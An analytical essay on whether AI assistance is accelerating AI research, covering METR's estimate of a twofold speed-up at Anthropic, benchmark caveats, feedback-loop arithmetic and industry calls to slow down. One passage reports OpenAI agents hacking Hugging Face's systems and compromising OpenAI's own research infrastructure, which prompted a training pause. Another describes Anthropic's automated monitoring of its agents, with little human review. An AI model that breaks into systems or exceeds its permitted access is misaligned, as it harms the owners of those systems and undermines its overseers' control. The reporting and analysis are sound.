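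Other data from Anthropic suggest that waiting for people is the slow part. In an internal study from October, described in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?*, agents directed by an employee spent about 80% of their session time waiting for human input. In a ten-hour session an agent would work for two hours, so an agent ten times as fast would still take 8.2 hours. The wait matters little if the employee is busy with other agents, but then the employee's attention limits how much gets done. Setting up and supervising AI took up 22% of sessions in spring 2026, up from 10% the previous autumn. A Russian report on the study, *Anthropic сократила джуниор-специалистов среди технических сотрудников с 27% до 9%* (2026), adds that in some teams, reading everything Claude produced could take more than half the working week.

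Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the factor of two ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises. The index may have underrated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the later rise, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do, which would make the comparison misleading. The index also favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and the pace before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

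The choice of benchmarks also matters. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thinks that Anthropic's index probably contains more coding and agent tasks, while gains in difficult mathematics drive more of the rise in Epoch's. He would watch Anthropic's more closely because coding agents matter more to the feedback loop. This is sensible, but Anthropic's index will overstate overall progress if AI is now improving fastest in the skills that the index weights most heavily.

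The length of the tasks that models can complete is another common measure. Anthropic writes that it now doubles about every four months, down from seven. In its examples, Claude Opus 3 could do software tasks that take a person four minutes, a model released a year later could do tasks that take an hour and a half, and one released a year after that could do twelve-hour tasks. That is about 4.5 doublings in the first year and 3 in the second. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but these three don't show growth speeding up.

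Acceleration may also have causes other than AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compares how well several curves, including straight lines and hyperbolas, predict data that were not used to fit them. Three of its four measures show strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. A better training method that people invented without AI's help could have produced the same acceleration. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration at Anthropic. It thought causes other than AI had probably mattered in late 2025 but could not explain why the faster pace had lasted.

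Outsiders can't check the reasoning behind the 80% figure, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied that publishing exactly what drives the speed-up would show others how to go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His explanation is reasonable, but the number most relevant to the feedback loop still rests largely on METR's judgement.

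### Does the loop sustain itself?

The report surprised many people who follow the subject. METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI risk researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. The report counts against the view that AI assistance would make no visible difference to AI progress.

If AI took over half of the work and then got no better at research, progress would double in speed and stay at that pace. For the feedback loop to keep accelerating progress by itself, the returns to research, r, must be above 1.

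The table compares four possibilities, all starting from twice the old pace. It counts progress in years' worth at the old pace.

| Each two years' worth of progress changes the pace by | Progress after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −20% | 1.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 0% | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| +20% | 2.2 | 5.0 | 8.7 |
| +100% | 3.4 | infinite after 17 months | |

If a steady pace on the index means exponential growth, as it would if the index were roughly logarithmic, the second row is the future Hall expected and the last two are hyperbolic. After a year, the first three rows differ by far less than the uncertainty in METR's estimate, so only the last would be easy to recognise by then. The successive estimates of 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 each include newer models than the one before, so they could be early signs of a rising pace. However, they could also reflect a single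 step up that became easier to see as data accumulated.

The factor of two can also be interpreted by analogy with Fermi's reactor. If AI only multiplies the improvements that people make, a doubled pace means that each improvement leads to half of another on average (k = 0.5), and the chain of improvements would die out if people stopped working. This estimate of k is probably too low, because one year is too short for the later improvements in the chain to appear. k may also be rising. But a doubled pace alone is not evidence that the loop could continue without the people and computing power still supplied from outside.

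Human researchers remain in charge. METR heard that Anthropic's research advances mainly through AI assistance, with signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon play a larger part. Anthropic argues that its evidence implies "compounding acceleration" even if Claude never learns to choose research directions well, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. People would then spend their time on the small share of work that sets directions. This is a good argument for a large speed-up but not for endless compounding, because by Amdahl's law the work left to people would limit the total speed-up.

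It is uncertain how soon such a limit would take hold. METR saw no evidence of a shortage of algorithms, computing power or data that would prevent further progress over the next twelve months. It was not confident in this conclusion, and it reported that its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, three unreleased Anthropic models finished training recently, one in July, one in August or September, and one in September or October. The interval between new models is therefore one or two months. The training runs may have overlapped, though, and we don't know how much each model helped develop the next.

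A better test would be the one Yudkowsky imagined for Intel. A laboratory could give one group of researchers the models from a year ago and another group the newest ones, have both work on similar problems, and compare their progress after several months. Anthropic's October study can't replace this test because it had no comparison group, and the company introduced agents while it was growing quickly and reorganising its teams. The experiment would slow a company in a race, since half of the researchers involved would have to work with outdated tools.

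### Stopping for two weeks

Sceptics often add that people can manage positive feedback, and in 2026 OpenAI tried to. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that OpenAI paused some training after finding that its models had hacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its own research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down the service in which its training ran, then restored it with many more restrictions. It stopped reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks. Some other work resumed under stronger controls, and some remained paused.

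This shows that a laboratory can stop an important part of its research almost at once. However, the pause was short, and its purpose was to respond to a break-in, not to slow the feedback loop. A laboratory working at twice its old pace could stop completely for two weeks every quarter and still advance about 1.7 times as fast as before.

On 7 August, OpenAI found preliminary evidence that Astra, its most advanced model, might have critical hacking abilities, and it restricted work on Astra to more secure environments. In the following week, the computing power going to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2%, but the amount going to other models rose by 17.2%, which made up for about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2%. OpenAI concluded that computing power stays valuable under new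 controls and will move to other uses. Its data don't show how much research progress this substitution preserved. Work on a weaker model may contribute less to the feedback loop, but a rule that covers one model clearly restrains the loop much less than a limit on total computing power would.

A company also has to notice that it should slow down. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* says that by that point the company plans to make its models much harder to steal and monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In August, Anthropic wrote that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the company's models as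 of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed its early-warning threshold.

On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before, it had published a document judging that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, observes that both statements can be true, because one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. If METR's suspicion about July is right, Anthropic took almost four months to make the determination, enough time for eight months' worth of progress at twice the old pace.

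Daily supervision of AI agents already depends on AI. In August, about 30,000 agents were running on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time. An automatic monitor checked more than a billion of their decisions that month and blocked about one in 47,000, or over 21,000. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people looked at around 50 of them. This may be a sensible use of human attention if the monitors pick out the right 50. It also means people can supervise more agents only by relying more on the monitors.

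Safety research has to keep up as well. In one week in July, safety work used about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research, and about 12% of the portion used by AI-run research. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* notes that these figures are conservative, because the company counted work that equally helped safety and capabilities as capability work.

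### Who would slow down first?

By September, several of the people leading the automation of AI research were asking for it to slow down. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules (Kahn 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*). On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and governments to regulate it. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call but disagreed about how to do it. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia opposed it, and President Trump dismissed fears about AI's risks as "a hoax". Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, reports that about 1,337 employees, including senior people from all the major Western AI laboratories, signed a statement asking the US government to help them pace AI progress.

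Employees need a government's help because their companies cannot easily slow down alone. In June, three months before Amodei's essay, Anthropic explained that one laboratory can pause immediately, but that this mostly changes who is in front. If the least cautious developers use the time to catch up, everyone may end up less safe. Anthropic expected to slow down or pause if the other leading developers did so too and everyone could verify it. But training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos, and a company that secretly continued while the rest stopped could take the lead. The arms-control treaties that Anthropic cited as precedents depended on decades of work on inspection and trust.

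Anthropic's work continued in the meantime. METR was still inside the company when Amodei published his essay, and it found the company working at about twice its previous speed in October. At least one of the three unreleased models finished training around the time the essay was published or later.

Amodei argued in a second essay, published in early December, that the right choices could make the risks very small. He defended Anthropic's strategy of a "race to the top", in which a company sets an example of responsible practice that customers and job applicants then reward. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is also racing to build superintelligence, which pushes others to race, and that a company could set the same example from second place. Amodei's mechanism probably works for safety practices that take few resources and help with recruitment,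 but not for slowing down, because a company that slows down gives up part of its lead and its competitors gain more by ignoring the example than by following it.
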